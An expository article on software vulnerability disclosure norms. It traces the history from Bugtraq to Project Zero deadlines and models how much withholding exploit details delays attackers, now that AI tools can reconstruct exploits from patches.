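# Disclosure Norms When AI Can Reconstruct Withheld Technical Details

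## Publishing and withholding details of a security flaw

Disclosure norms are the customs and written policies for deciding how much to publish about a dangerous discovery. Computer security has the most developed ones. Someone who discovers a flaw in widely used software commonly warns its makers first, tells the public later, and withholds the technical details until users have had time to install a fix. AI researchers face a similar choice when their findings could do harm.

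Publishing a warning about a security flaw while withholding the technical details relies on those details being hard to work out from the warning. For most of the history of computing, doing so took skill and time, but AI models can now do some of the work. Whether withholding still protects anyone depends on the steps by which a flaw becomes public, which are easiest to see in an invented case.

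### One flaw, from discovery to repair

Larder is an imaginary library, a piece of code that programmers build into other programs, for opening compressed archives. One volunteer maintains it, several Linux distributions ship it, and a phone maker uses it in a file manager. A researcher testing Larder with malformed archives notices that it reads a number from the top of the file without checking it. A false number makes Larder write data past the end of the memory reserved for it. This mistake, called a buffer overrun, is a vulnerability because an outsider could use it to do things on a computer that its owner did not allow.

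So far she only suspects this. To show that the flaw is real, she builds a proof of concept, a minimal demonstration, which in this case is an archive that makes Larder crash. An exploit goes further. It is working code or input that uses the vulnerability, here an archive that gives its sender control of the computer. Getting from the crash to that control can be most of the work. Google Project Zero (2019), a Google team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' software, wrote that almost all of its published proofs of concept would need substantial further research and development before an attacker could use them.

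On day 1 the researcher writes privately to the maintainer, attaches the crashing archive and gives the date on which she will publish. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of what AI systems can do in this field, gives 90 days as the common period before publication. Only the researcher and the maintainer now know about the flaw. If she had failed to reach the maintainer, she could have gone to CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, and more people would have found out. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC generally informs anyone it trusts who can contribute to a solution, often including vendors whose own products turn out not to have the flaw.

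By day 40 the maintainer has a patch, the change to the software that removes the vulnerability. He has also obtained an identifier for a CVE record, the flaw's entry in a public catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. The record will hold little more than the identifier and a short description, but many of the tools that companies use to scan their networks for unpatched software rely on databases that in turn rely on CVE identifiers. CERT/CC's *Public Awareness* warns that databases, scanners and the people who install patches can miss a fix that has no identifier.

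Most users get Larder as part of a Linux system, so the maintainer wants distributors to have repaired packages ready on the day he publishes. He next writes to a private mailing list for distributors, whose members accept an embargo, an agreement to say nothing until a set date. Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists* caps the embargo at 14 days and recommends fewer than seven. Members may tell only colleagues who need the information to prepare the fix. They may not hint at the flaw to anyone else or release an unexplained fix to customers early.

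On day 47 the embargo ends. The maintainer releases the patch, distributors release their packages, and the CVE record appears along with a short advisory urging people to update. Attackers learn of the flaw when everyone else does. Nobody has published instructions for an attack, but the old and new versions of Larder are both public, so anyone can compare them. Google Project Zero therefore treats a public source-code patch as usually equivalent to disclosure, even if nobody has labelled it as a security fix. Openwall similarly holds that reporters should normally stop treating a flaw as private once the fix is in a public repository.

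The researcher waits another 30 days and publishes her full account, including the crashing archive, on day 77. Careful users have updated by then, but many others have not. Lbath and colleagues cite a measurement showing that enterprises can need more than six months to patch 90 percent of their machines. The phone maker's fix takes longer, and phone owners remain exposed until the company has noticed the new version of Larder, built it into its own software, and sent an update to phones. Willis (2025), announcing a policy change at Project Zero, called the first part of that delay the "upstream patch gap".

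### Telling everyone, telling the maintainer, telling no one

The researcher chose coordinated disclosure, which means telling the maintainer privately and publishing after a patch or a deadline. Posting everything to a public mailing list on day 1 would have been full disclosure, which means publishing all details at once, whether or not a patch exists. Project Zero has reserved the phrase "coordinated vulnerability disclosure" for an older arrangement in which the vendor alone chose the date, and has contrasted its own deadlines with that arrangement. The broader sense of the term, which is now common, covers both approaches.

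She could also have kept the flaw secret permanently. According to CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices*, finders usually do this in the hope that attackers will never learn of the flaw, and vendors do it to protect trade secrets or avoid bad press. It is hard to tell whether secrecy works, because undisclosed flaws leave no public data. Permanent secrecy is still part of ordinary commercial practice. HackerOne runs programmes that reward people for finding flaws, and its guide *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* describes a setting for private programmes that bars any report from ever becoming public.

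CERT/CC accepts that when an attack could endanger lives, it may be prudent to withhold a report with no set end date, until patching or obsolescence has reduced the number of vulnerable systems. Any sign that an adversary knows of the flaw reopens the decision. A vendor can also inform only its own customers, which makes sense if it can reach all of them, but Larder's maintainer has no list of his users.

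CERT/CC's *Why Coordinate Vulnerability Disclosures?* cites Carnegie Mellon research which found that neither immediate full disclosure nor permanent secrecy is best for society. The remaining questions are when to disclose and how much detail to include, which people have debated since the early 1990s.

### What each change of practice was meant to fix

The first complaint was that advisories from CERT, as people then called the centre, were too vague. These short notices named a faulty program and listed the vendors with a repaired version. System administrators whose vendor was missing from the list could not tell whether they were at risk. In *Pro Disclosure*, Corey (1994) wrote that the advisories often left him wondering what the bug was. He paraphrased one as a warning that a program had a problem and that no user should have access to it. Corey preferred notices with instructions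 for reproducing the flaw, because an administrator could then test a machine and perhaps repair it without waiting for the vendor.

He was writing on Bugtraq, a public mailing list that Scott Chasin had started in November 1993 out of dissatisfaction with CERT. Its policy was to publish vulnerabilities whatever the vendor did. An earlier, semi-private list called Zardoz had tried to keep such details among vetted administrators, but its postings circulated among hackers anyway. By February 2000 Bugtraq had more than 40,000 subscribers.

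Publication also put pressure on vendors. Corey recalled that people had known about a hole in the mail program sendmail through many versions, but an update followed very quickly once somebody posted a how-to on a public forum. Elias Levy, who moderated Bugtraq from 1996, made the same point to the press in 2000. He said many vendors dismissed a flaw as "merely a theoretical problem" and took it seriously only once an exploit existed, according to Government Technology's *CERT Crafts New Policy for Publishing Software Flaws*.

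Rauch (1999), in *The Future of Vulnerability Disclosure?*, made a fuller case for publishing. He had helped found SecurityFocus, which by then ran Bugtraq, so he was not neutral. He argued that the "quiet" approach assumes the honest person who reports a flaw was the first to find it, when attackers may have had an exploit for months or years. He added that exploits often surfaced between the private report and the patch. Rauch conceded that full disclosure gives dangerous code to people who may misuse it. As reassurance, he cited a recent flaw in Microsoft's web server that left millions of machines vulnerable, of which relatively few were attacked after publication. This is only one case, and Rauch himself said it is hard to know what would have happened if nobody had published.

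In October 2000, CERT/CC adopted a policy of publishing flaws 45 days after they were first reported, whether or not a patch existed, though it could publish earlier or later in exceptional cases. According to Russ Cooper, who ran a rival list, many people believed that the centre knew of flaws and told only the vendor. CERT/CC (2000) explained that people who found flaws and saw no responsible route to publication often felt they had to go public themselves to make the vendor act. It refused to distribute exploits because it judged that they help few people compared with the number harmed by attackers who use them. The research director of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, told reporters that the delay would help the wrong side, "because the bad guys don't need 45 days". The centre still uses the 45-day limit.

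Google Project Zero set its 90-day deadline because vendors were slow to fix flaws. For over a decade before the team existed, its researchers had reported flaws and let vendors decide when to publish. Project Zero recalled that many fixes took more than six months and some never came. These delays would hardly matter if only the reporter and the vendor knew of a flaw, but the team saw growing evidence that attackers were finding or buying many of the same ones. It therefore gave every vendor 90 days, then published whether or not the flaw was fixed. By July 2025, vendors had met the deadline for 95.5 percent of its reports.

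Vendors disliked this. MacRumors' *Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy* (2015) describes the controversy after the team exposed flaws that Apple and Microsoft had not repaired in time. The team responded with a 14-day grace period for vendors that had already scheduled a patch. In 2021 it added 30 days between patch and publication so that users could install the update, which is why the researcher waits from day 47 to day 77. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) abolished both allowances in November 2026 and announced shorter deadlines to come, citing AI.

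### Seven levels of detail

Much of this history concerns when to disclose a flaw, but how much detail to disclose matters as much. Someone who finds a flaw can publish nothing, a working attack, or any of several levels of detail in between.

| Level | What is public | In the Larder case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | That a flaw exists | A popular open-source library has a serious vulnerability |
| 2 | The product | The library is Larder |
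| 3 | The type of flaw | It is a buffer overrun |
| 4 | The location | It is in the code that reads the top of the archive |
| 5 | The patch | The changed lines, which anyone can compare with the old ones |
| 6 | A proof of concept | An archive that makes Larder crash |
| 7 | A working exploit | An archive that takes over the computer that opens it |

The levels are only roughly in order. A patch normally reveals the flaw's location and often its type, so anyone who publishes level 5 has also published levels 3 and 4, even unintentionally. A CVE record usually sits at level 3 and sometimes reaches level 4. Anything from level 1 to level 5 is a partial description, meaning a published part of a finding that stops short of a working method. Reconstruction means working out the withheld part from the public part, which corresponds to moving from a lower level in the table to a higher one.

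Policies differ in how much they disclose. In July 2025 Project Zero began level 2 disclosure, announcing the vendor, the product, the report date and the deadline about a week after each private report. Willis promised that the notice would include no technical detail and called it "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". The Linux kernel's developers disclose more. Pogorelec (2026), in *Linux kernel rewrites its security bug reporting rules*, reports that they now want bugs found with AI described and patched in public with no embargo (levels 3 to 5), while the input that triggers the bug goes to the maintainers privately, which keeps levels 6 and 7 closed.

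Publishing at a low level of detail has disadvantages for defenders. Disclosure is meant to prompt action, and CERT/CC notes that it has failed if the details are too thin to do so. Fewer people are likely to install a repair if the vendor doesn't mention the flaw, a practice called a "silent fix". At a higher level of detail, a proof of concept lets security staff check that a patch works and recognise some attacks. Corey's 1994 complaint was about advisories that went no further than level 2.

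The finder gains time in return. CERT/CC describes the goal of limited disclosure as slowing attackers long enough for others to develop and deploy a fix. Openwall lets a reporter publish the description first and the exploit up to 30 days later, and says the delay may reasonably match the reporter's own estimate of how long somebody else would need to develop an exploit. That estimate used to be about how long a person would need. Even then it was unreliable at level 5, because attackers studied patches and, in Project Zero's experience, soon had the full details.

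Silvanovich now estimates that an attacker needs almost no time to get the details of a bug from its patch. The computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy argues that AI agents can work from even less than a patch, turning public clues about a vulnerability into a working exploit, according to a summary in InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026). Lbath and colleagues, however, found no noticeable change so far in the recorded time between disclosure and attack. If a model can get from level 2 or 3 to level 7, it is unclear what stopping at the lower level achieves.

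## The argument for withholding, premise by premise

Anyone who holds back part of a true finding assumes that spreading it could do harm. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, gave this kind of danger its name. He defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. A working exploit clearly fits the definition. But a finder who publishes a warning and keeps the exploit back also relies on four premises:

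1. Attackers do not have the finding, and they will not soon get it through a leak or through rediscovery, which means finding it independently.
2. What the finder publishes is not enough for attackers to reconstruct the rest quickly.
3. Defenders use the time they gain.
4. Secrecy costs defenders less than it costs attackers.

The researcher who found Larder's overrun relied on all four premises. She assumed that nobody else knew about the overrun, that the patch would not lead attackers to a working archive within hours, that users would update between day 47 and day 77, and that they could manage without her crashing archive until then. She could have been wrong about any of these, and each mistake would call for a different response.

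### What attackers know and what they can work out

Suppose that, as Rauch warned, an attacker had found the overrun first. Keeping quiet would not protect users from that attacker, and they would not know to stop opening archives from strangers. The finder should then warn them at once, even without a patch. Withholding the exploit may still keep it from other attackers, so a weaker case for secrecy remains.

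Some advocates of openness go further and assume that attackers generally know about software flaws already. Peter Swire, a law professor who had worked on computer security at the White House, examined this belief in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004). He compared it to the strong form of the efficient capital markets hypothesis, which holds that share prices already reflect all information, public or private. If the same were true of software flaws, attackers would learn nothing when one was published.

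Shostack (2004), in *Swire on Disclosure*, thought this overstated what the advocates needed to claim, because attackers can succeed without knowing everything. He described three markets for information about flaws: a public one, a restricted one in which trusted organisations share reports, and an underground one. He wrote that it is hard to know how good the underground market is. A finder can therefore seldom check whether attackers found a flaw first.

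The point about knowing enough applies equally to partial descriptions. Swire discussed it in a comment on Shostack's post. An investor needs the best available information to beat the market, but a hacker needs only enough to proceed, especially if he can keep attacking until something works. Swire accepted that, to the extent that this is true, there is less reason to withhold information.

Shostack also distrusted people's estimates of what attackers can learn. Defenders who estimate too low make bad decisions, and he imagined one saying "that'll take them weeks to figure out". A finder who names only the product and the type of flaw is making the same kind of estimate.

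Bostrom's categories help explain why a short description can give away so much. A data hazard is specific dangerous information, such as a weapon blueprint. An idea hazard is a general idea that can be dangerous without such detail. For example, the idea of using fission to make a bomb may be all the guidance a suitably prepared developer needs, and a demonstration that a bomb is possible makes it more likely that someone else will succeed. An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to one promising option among many that were already public.

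Larder's exploit is a data hazard, and the statement that Larder has a buffer overrun is closer to an idea hazard. Even naming Larder draws attackers' attention to it. Its source code was already public, but they had no particular reason to search it rather than thousands of other libraries. Bostrom adds that clumsy attempts at suppression often backfire, because an adversary who notices one may infer that the secret is valuable. A finder who announces that some details are too dangerous to publish takes that risk.

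The danger of an idea depends on who is equipped to use it, and an AI model that can search code and write exploits enlarges that group. If reconstruction becomes quick, a partial description gives attackers most of what full publication would have given them, while defenders still lack the material they need for testing. The finder would then do better to say nothing until a patch is ready or, if a description is already public, to add whatever defenders can use.

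### What defenders do with the time

Before a patch exists, the most important defender is usually the vendor. Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and Hao Xu modelled the vendor's choice in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (2008). In their model, a social planner (which could be a body like CERT/CC) sets a protected period before disclosure, and the vendor then decides when to release its patch. Patching faster costs the vendor more money, and it bears only part of its customers' losses from attacks, so it typically patches later than would be best for society.

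The planner can push the vendor to produce a patch faster by shortening the protected period, since disclosure without a patch exposes customers to attack and the vendor shares in their losses. If the period is too short, customers are exposed before any vendor could reasonably have finished a patch. The best policy balances the two effects. The analysis also covers workarounds, which are steps users can take to protect themselves without a patch. If enough users can take them, disclosure does less damage, and the vendor may reasonably release its patch afterwards.

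On this account, the length of the delay partly determines how well defenders use it, and a finder who offers unlimited time may get a slower patch. But the argument depends on the vendor being able to work faster. It applies better to a large company that has put off a repair than to Larder's volunteer, who may already be working on the flaw every evening and would gain no extra programmers from a deadline.

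If users don't install a patch after it comes out, keeping the exploit secret any longer achieves little, and publishing a demonstration may persuade some of them to act. Corey had a similar experience with sendmail, except that the vendor needed persuading.

### What secrecy costs defenders

Swire's model addresses this drawback most directly. According to Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, a synopsis of his article, he asked how much disclosure would help attackers and how much it would help defenders. He named the four resulting cases after settings where each is typical.

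| | Disclosure helps defenders little | Disclosure helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Disclosure helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Disclosure helps attackers a lot** | Military and intelligence | Information sharing |

Secrecy makes most sense in the military case. A navy can tell its own captains about a weakness and order them to correct it, so announcing it publicly would mainly inform the enemy. In the open source case, outsiders who read the code can improve it, and attackers learn little they didn't already know. Information sharing is harder to judge because disclosure would help both attackers and defenders. The abstract that Farber (2004) forwarded to his mailing list in *more on Interesting article on security and disclosure* gives the example of the FBI and the CIA exchanging information.

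Larder's position in this table changes as the repair progresses. On day 1, the maintainer is almost the only defender who can use the details, so the position resembles the military one. By day 40 the distributors need them too, and an embargoed mailing list is a way to share them with those defenders alone. Once the patch is public, the people who need to act are scattered across companies and homes. Swire concluded that disclosure helps defenders more when there are many third-party users, no good way to reach only the friendly ones, and no hierarchy that can make them install a defence. All three conditions apply to Larder's users.

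If attackers can quickly work out an exploit from the patch, publishing a proof of concept gives them little more, but it still helps security staff check their machines. This moves the flaw from the information-sharing case towards the open source one.

That conclusion treats attackers as a single group, but they differ a great deal. Commey's *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) models whether developers should release powerful AI models, and separates sophisticated adversaries from opportunistic ones. It compares how long each of these groups, and defenders, would take to get an adequate substitute if the developer withheld the original. The baseline uses assumed rather than measured averages of 1.05 years for sophisticated adversaries and 1.43 years for defenders.

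With those inputs, adversaries have about a 61 percent chance of having a substitute after one year, and defenders have about a 50 percent chance. Immediate release would raise both figures to 100 percent, a gain of 39 points for adversaries and 50 for defenders, so withholding would hold back defenders more. Opportunistic attackers, however, have almost no other way to get the capability, so release gives them nearly all of it.

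The same reasoning applies to exploits. A well-equipped group might rebuild the Larder attack in a day with an AI model, while an administrator at a small firm has neither the time nor the skill to build a test for the flaw. Withholding the proof of concept therefore hurts the administrator more than the group. But it also keeps a ready-made attack from petty criminals, who are numerous enough that this could easily determine whether withholding does more good than harm. Commey compared four release policies and found that each was best for some inputs, and that the results depended heavily on the ranges chosen. The model is more useful for identifying what to measure than for recommending a policy.

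Some costs of secrecy are harder to model. Bostrom notes that policies restricting information have often served special interests, and he quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz on insiders who owe their status to their access to secrets. A vendor that wants to avoid bad press can give the same reason for silence as a researcher who wants to protect users, and outsiders can't easily tell the difference. Bostrom also worries that frequent exceptions could weaken the habit of reporting truthfully. He does not weigh these costs against the dangers of openness, but he says that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to ignore it.

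### How long withholding delays an attack

The first two premises together determine how much time a finder gains. Attackers get a working attack on whichever of three dates comes first: the date of rediscovery (*R*), the date of a leak (*L*) or the date of reconstruction (*C*). If the finder had published everything, rediscovery or a leak could still have come first, but otherwise attackers would have had the attack on the date when full publication made it possible (*F*). The delay gained is the difference:

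delay = min(*R*, *L*, *C*) − min(*R*, *L*, *F*)

Here "min" means the earliest of the dates in brackets. Suppose publishing an exploit with Larder's patch would let attackers strike on day 47. The researcher withholds the exploit, and attackers need until day 61 to reconstruct it from the patch. If nobody rediscovers or leaks it, she gains 14 days. If an attacker finds it independently on day 55, she gains eight. If an attacker has had it since day 20, both terms equal 20 and she gains nothing.

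She cannot know these dates in advance, but she can assign them probabilities, as Commey does for the ways an adversary might get an AI model, such as theft or independent development. If each route has a constant chance of succeeding on any day, the average wait for the first success is one divided by the sum of the daily rates. For example, if rediscovery and leaks would each take 100 days on average, and reconstruction 14, the average wait for whichever comes first is about 10.9 days.

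Preventing every leak would lengthen the delay only to 12.3 days. Cutting reconstruction time to one day would shorten it to slightly less than a day, and even complete discretion among distributors would then make little difference. This calculation favors the finder by treating the routes as independent, because a better AI model could speed up rediscovery and reconstruction at the same time.

### Before and after the patch

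The value of a delay depends on whether a patch exists. If the researcher had followed Project Zero's 2025 practice and announced on day 8 that Larder had a flaw, the details would have had to stay secret for another 39 days, until the patch reached the public on day 47. Attackers who took 14 days to find the overrun from the announcement could have begun attacking on day 22, while every copy of Larder was still vulnerable.

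Those 14 days would shorten the period of unprotected attack from 39 days to 25. This may help a user whom no attacker reaches before the patch, but an automated attack needs to reach each machine only once. For most purposes, a delay helps only if it lasts until users have a patch or at least a workaround.

After the patch, the benefit grows gradually as people install it. A simple illustration is to assume that users patch half of the remaining vulnerable machines every 27 days. The figure has some basis in fact: Lbath and colleagues cite measurements in which software that updated itself silently reached half of its vulnerable machines in 27 days, compared with 41 for manual updates. The share still exposed after *t* days is then

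share exposed = (1/2)<sup>*t*/27</sup>

About 70 percent of the machines are still vulnerable when attacks start after a 14-day delay, compared with about 97 percent after a one-day delay. The longer delay protects 30 machines in every hundred and the shorter one protects between two and three, so cutting reconstruction time from 14 days to one removes more than nine-tenths of the benefit.

The result is similar when measured by total time at risk. If attacks began on the day the patch was released, the average machine would spend about 39 days unpatched and under threat. A one-day delay in attacks would reduce this to 38 days, and a 14-day delay to 27.

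The result depends heavily on patching speed, which varies widely in practice. Cyentia's *Patching, Fast and Slow* reports a vulnerability half-life (the time defenders take to remove half of the vulnerabilities) of 36 days on Microsoft systems and 369 days on network appliances. The table applies the same formula to these half-lives and to two shorter, invented ones.

| Time to patch half of the remaining machines | Exposed after a 1-day delay | Exposed after a 14-day delay |
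|---|---|---|
| 1 day (invented) | 50% | Under 0.1% |
| 7 days (invented) | 91% | 25% |
| 27 days (the main illustration) | 97% | 70% |
| 36 days (Microsoft systems) | 98% | 76% |
| 369 days (network appliances) | 99.8% | 97% |

For network appliances, even the 14-day delay provides very little protection, so quick reconstruction removes very little. Users who patch half their machines in a day get real protection from even one day of secrecy. The loss is largest between these extremes, for defenders who patch fairly quickly. If they patch half their machines in seven days, faster reconstruction leaves an extra 66 machines in every hundred exposed, compared with 28 in the main illustration.

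Users could make up the loss by patching even faster. In this model, exposure depends only on the delay divided by the half-life. If the delay falls from 14 days to one, users would have to patch 14 times as fast to leave the same 70 percent exposed, which means patching half of their machines in slightly under two days.

All of these figures assume that patching continues at a constant rate, when in fact it slows. A steady 36-day half-life would leave fewer than one machine in a thousand vulnerable after a year, but Cyentia found about 15 percent of vulnerabilities still open on Microsoft systems. Evidently, the easy repairs happen first. The illustration therefore probably understates how much users patch in the first two weeks and certainly understates how many machines remain exposed much later.

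The researcher also planned to publish everything 30 days after the patch, which would end the delay if nothing else already had. Commey similarly argues that selected defenders given early access to an AI model gain a real head start only if they deploy their protection before adversaries find a substitute and before the developer releases the model to everyone. In Larder's case, with the 27-day half-life and a random reconstruction time that averages 14 days, about 25 percent of machines are patched before attackers reconstruct the details and before she publishes. If the average reconstruction time falls to one day, the share drops to about 2.5 percent.

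### The objection from security through obscurity

Security specialists often dismiss secrecy with the slogan "no security through obscurity", meaning that a system is not safe if its safety depends on nobody understanding it. Swire (2004), in *New paper on Security and Obscurity*, contrasted this with the military slogan "loose lips sink ships" and asked how disclosure could both improve security and harm it.

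The specialists' slogan comes from Kerckhoffs' principle, a nineteenth-century rule that a cipher should remain secure even when the enemy knows exactly how it works, provided the enemy lacks the key. *Security by Obscurity*, a post from Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, gives two reasons why a key makes a better secret than a design. People can use different keys in different places, so losing one does limited damage. They can also calculate how much effort guessing a random key would take, but nobody can predict how hard a design will be to guess.

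An unpatched flaw is a bad secret for two reasons. Every copy of Larder contains the same overrun, so one discovery endangers them all, and nobody can calculate when that discovery will come. These are good reasons to repair Larder instead of trusting that attackers will never look, but they do not show that the researcher should publish an exploit before the repair is ready.

She is relying on secrecy for a limited time, which is closer to the troopship example Princeton CITP uses to explain why armed forces sometimes have to keep a design secret. Nobody can encrypt a ship, so the navy hides its route until it arrives. Larder's overrun similarly needs to stay secret only until users have installed the patch.

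Swire posted his article to the Full Disclosure mailing list and defended this middle position against its readers in *Response to comments on Security and Obscurity* (2004). He agreed that ciphers should withstand disclosure of the algorithm, and asked how far that assumption extends to other things. He thought secrecy works best against a first attack, and less well when attackers can try many times, learn from each attempt and share what they learn.

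Software usually allows all of this. An attacker can run Larder on his own computer and feed it malformed archives all night without alerting anyone. Barry Fitzgerald, one of the readers who replied to Swire, argued that people can eventually extract the secrets of anything they possess, and that even the military does not keep its secrets forever. This is a strong argument against permanent secrecy, but it leaves room for a delay shorter than the time extraction takes.

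Finders still have to guess how long withholding details will delay attackers. A researcher cannot calculate the effort of reconstructing her attack the way a cryptographer calculates the effort of guessing a key, and an estimate based on human attackers may be far too long for attackers with AI models. She can reduce the damage from a wrong guess by having a patch ready before she publishes any description. If nobody can patch the flaw, she does not have this option, and withholding the details indefinitely is the kind of secrecy that Kerckhoffs' principle warns against.

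## Independent discovery and broken embargoes

Larder's researcher could lose her secret if somebody else found the overrun independently, somebody who knew let it slip, or an outsider heard that something was wrong with Larder and went looking. Researchers had tried to measure independent discovery before AI models could do much of the searching. The evidence on leaks and hints comes mostly from individual cases, including two flaws in the programming language PHP that involved many leaks and hints in October 2026.

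### How often two people found the same flaw

An intelligence agency that finds a flaw can report it to the vendor or keep it for spying. Keeping it puts the public at less risk if outsiders seldom find the same flaw, so governments had their own reason to ask how often that happens. Two studies published in 2017 tried to measure it.

Ablon and Bogart's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* draws on private records of more than 200 zero-days, which are flaws that the software's maker does not know about. Their employer, the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, had obtained the records from a vulnerability research group. Ablon and Bogart estimated that outsiders discover only about 5.7 percent of such a stockpile within a year, according to Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*. A quarter of the flaws stayed secret for less than about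 18 months and another quarter for more than nine and a half years, as SiliconANGLE's *Rand finds that unknown 'zero-day' flaws hang around a long time* (2017) reported.

If the risk that someone else would find Larder's overrun is a constant 5.7 percent a year, the risk over the 47 days between the private report and the patch is about 0.75 percent, which the researcher could reasonably ignore.

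*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) gives a higher figure, based on records of flaws in widely used software. Its first version covered more than 4,300 flaws in Chrome, Firefox, Android and the encryption library OpenSSL, and put rediscovery within a year at 15 to 20 percent, according to Naked Security, a news site run by the security company Sophos. The data were online, and critics questioned the Chrome records. The revised version, from October 2017, gives 12.7 percent overall, 10.8 percent for Chrome and 21.9 percent for Android.

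### Why the two estimates differ

The flaws in RAND's sample came from people who wanted to keep them secret. A flaw that many researchers were about to report would not have stayed in such a collection for long, so the sample probably leans towards flaws that are hard to find. Herr and colleagues instead studied already reported flaws in products that many researchers examine with similar tools.

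The studies also differed in what counted as a second discovery. RAND could usually tell that an outsider had found one of its flaws only if the outsider made it public. If a foreign agency found the same flaw and kept it secret, RAND would have no record of it, and the estimate would be too low. A vendor can record a second finder as soon as that person sends in a report. But its records can also contain duplicates that mean little, such as the same crash found twice by an automated testing tool, which would push the estimate up.

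RAND's figure is a yearly rate, while the revised figure from Herr and colleagues is the share of all flaws in their dataset that were rediscovered. The timing of rediscovery matters more for a finder planning a short period of secrecy. In the Chrome and Android records, more than 60 percent of rediscoveries came within a month of the original disclosure. Applying that share to the overall rates gives roughly a 6.5 percent chance of rediscovery in the first month for a Chrome flaw and 13 percent for an Android one. RAND's rate, spread evenly over the year, gives about 0.5 percent. The two studies therefore differ by more than a factor of ten over the first month of an embargo, compared with about a factor of two in their overall figures.

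This clustering makes sense if researchers take up the same new tool at about the same time, or examine the same new code. Because of the clustering, the constant rate that the earlier Larder calculations used for simplicity can badly understate the early risk.

People in the industry disagreed about RAND's figure. Flashpoint, a threat intelligence company, called the collision rate "entirely too low even at first glance" in a published critique and complained that nobody outside RAND could check the data. Brown of Exodus, which had recently supplied a Firefox zero-day to a law enforcement customer, told Motherboard that in his experience a zero-day lasts about a year on average and three years at most.

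For a popular open-source library such as Larder, the higher estimate is the better guide, because Larder resembles the software in those records and the researcher is reporting the flaw rather than keeping it secret. But neither study observed attackers directly, since RAND looked at outsiders who published flaws and Herr and colleagues looked at people who reported them. The chance that a criminal finds a flaw and tells no one could be higher or lower than either figure. Lawfare's *Rediscovering Vulnerabilities* points out that rediscovery also has a benefit. Every additional finder makes the vendor more likely to hear of the flaw, so a flaw that an attacker has kept secret stops being useful sooner.

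### Five flaws in nginx

Lbath and colleagues observe that coordinated disclosure is based on the assumption that discovery is scarce, and they cite RAND's 5.7 percent as the estimate behind it. They also give a reason to doubt that the assumption still holds. CVE records credited 10,326 distinct finders in the first ten months of 2026, about 2.6 times as many as a year earlier, and 70 percent of the credits went to people who had never been credited before. With more people searching, the same flaw should be found independently more often, unless there are so many flaws that searchers rarely find the same one. The number of published flaws more than doubled over the same period, and Lbath and colleagues saw no sign that flaws were running out in the code whose age they could determine.

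Credits for individual flaws show collisions in more detail. In November 2026, the security company Xint and several other groups received credit for flaws in nginx, a widely used web server. *Disclosing an Internet Breaker* (Leano, 2026) gives Xint's account. Two of its researchers found the first flaw with an AI system they had built. The company then added what they had learned to its product, and a colleague ran it on 50,000 lines of nginx code without human guidance. Within 90 minutes, it had found four more critical flaws. A language model produced a proof of concept for each in less than ten minutes, though the researchers needed a few more days to develop working exploits.

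Xint reported all five flaws on 16 October, and F5, the company that maintains nginx, released the patch on 19 November. The reports took 11 of those 34 days to reach nginx's own developers. F5 credited Xint alone for three of the flaws. Several other researchers reported a fourth after Xint did, and Leano concedes that someone else may have reported the fifth before Xint.

Other people found two of the five flaws, or 40 percent, during a short embargo. This is nearly worthless as an estimate of a general rate, because with five cases the usual 95 percent confidence interval runs from 5 to 85 percent. If each flaw had only the 12.7 percent chance of overlap that Herr and colleagues measured, two or more of five would still overlap about 12 percent of the time. With a 5.7 percent chance, it would happen about 3 percent of the time. These calculations also assume the flaws were independent,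 but all five were in the same program and people were searching it in the same months. The case also attracted attention partly because several groups were claiming credit, and embargoes without a collision attract less interest.

The five cases show that separate teams can converge on the same severe flaws in heavily examined software within weeks. They are weaker evidence on whether anyone else found the three flaws that only Xint reported. Leano takes the sole credits as a sign that nobody did, but the credits would not include an attacker who found a flaw and did not report it to F5.

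Changes in crediting practice complicate any comparison with 2017. Leano writes that open-source maintainers used to credit only the first report and have recently begun to credit every independent one. Shared credits could therefore become more common even if collisions did not.

The full set of reports a project receives would be better evidence of independent discovery than the credits it publishes. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) reports that between 1 July and mid-October the PHP security team published 15 CVE records and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. The Foundation does not count the duplicates separately, so the total does not give a rediscovery rate. Readers could calculate one only if a project published the date of every report of each confirmed flaw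 and said whether the reporters had been in contact.

### Kaminsky's DNS flaw, 2008

When many organisations have to prepare a repair together, independent discovery is only part of the risk. Dan Kaminsky faced this in 2008, when he found a flaw in DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Katie Moussouris, then at Microsoft, helped him gather the people who would have to fix it. In *PHP2Shell* (2026), Moussouris calls this effort the first attempt to coordinate a disclosure among so many parties.

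To give users time to install the patches, the participants fixed the flaw in a way that did not immediately reveal its cause, which would have taken some skill to work out. Kaminsky also begged other researchers not to speculate in public. The secret lasted 13 days after the patches shipped, until the security firm Matasano accidentally published a blog post about the flaw.

At the patching speed assumed for Larder, users would have patched about 28 percent of the vulnerable machines in those 13 days. That is a modest gain for so much effort, though the operators of large DNS servers may well have patched faster than the average user.

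### PHP2Shell, 2026

PHP runs on roughly 70 percent of the websites whose server-side language is known. The two flaws known as PHP2Shell could let an outsider run code on a PHP server without logging in. A PHP developer noticed the first signs of the more serious flaw in 2024 while fixing something else. Nobody had found a concrete way to exploit it, every proposed fix had drawbacks, and work stalled for months. The PHP Foundation, which pays several of the language's developers, has since called that delay a structural failure.

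Several parties then reported the flaw within two weeks of each other. The security firm Calif began auditing PHP on 30 July 2026 under an OpenAI programme called Patch the Planet, and on 11 August it reported that an outsider could use the flaw to run code. OpenAI reported the same root cause that day, and Wiz, another security company, followed on 24 August. PHP released its patches on 21 October, 71 days after the first report. At RAND's rate, an independent discovery in that time would have been about 1 percent likely.

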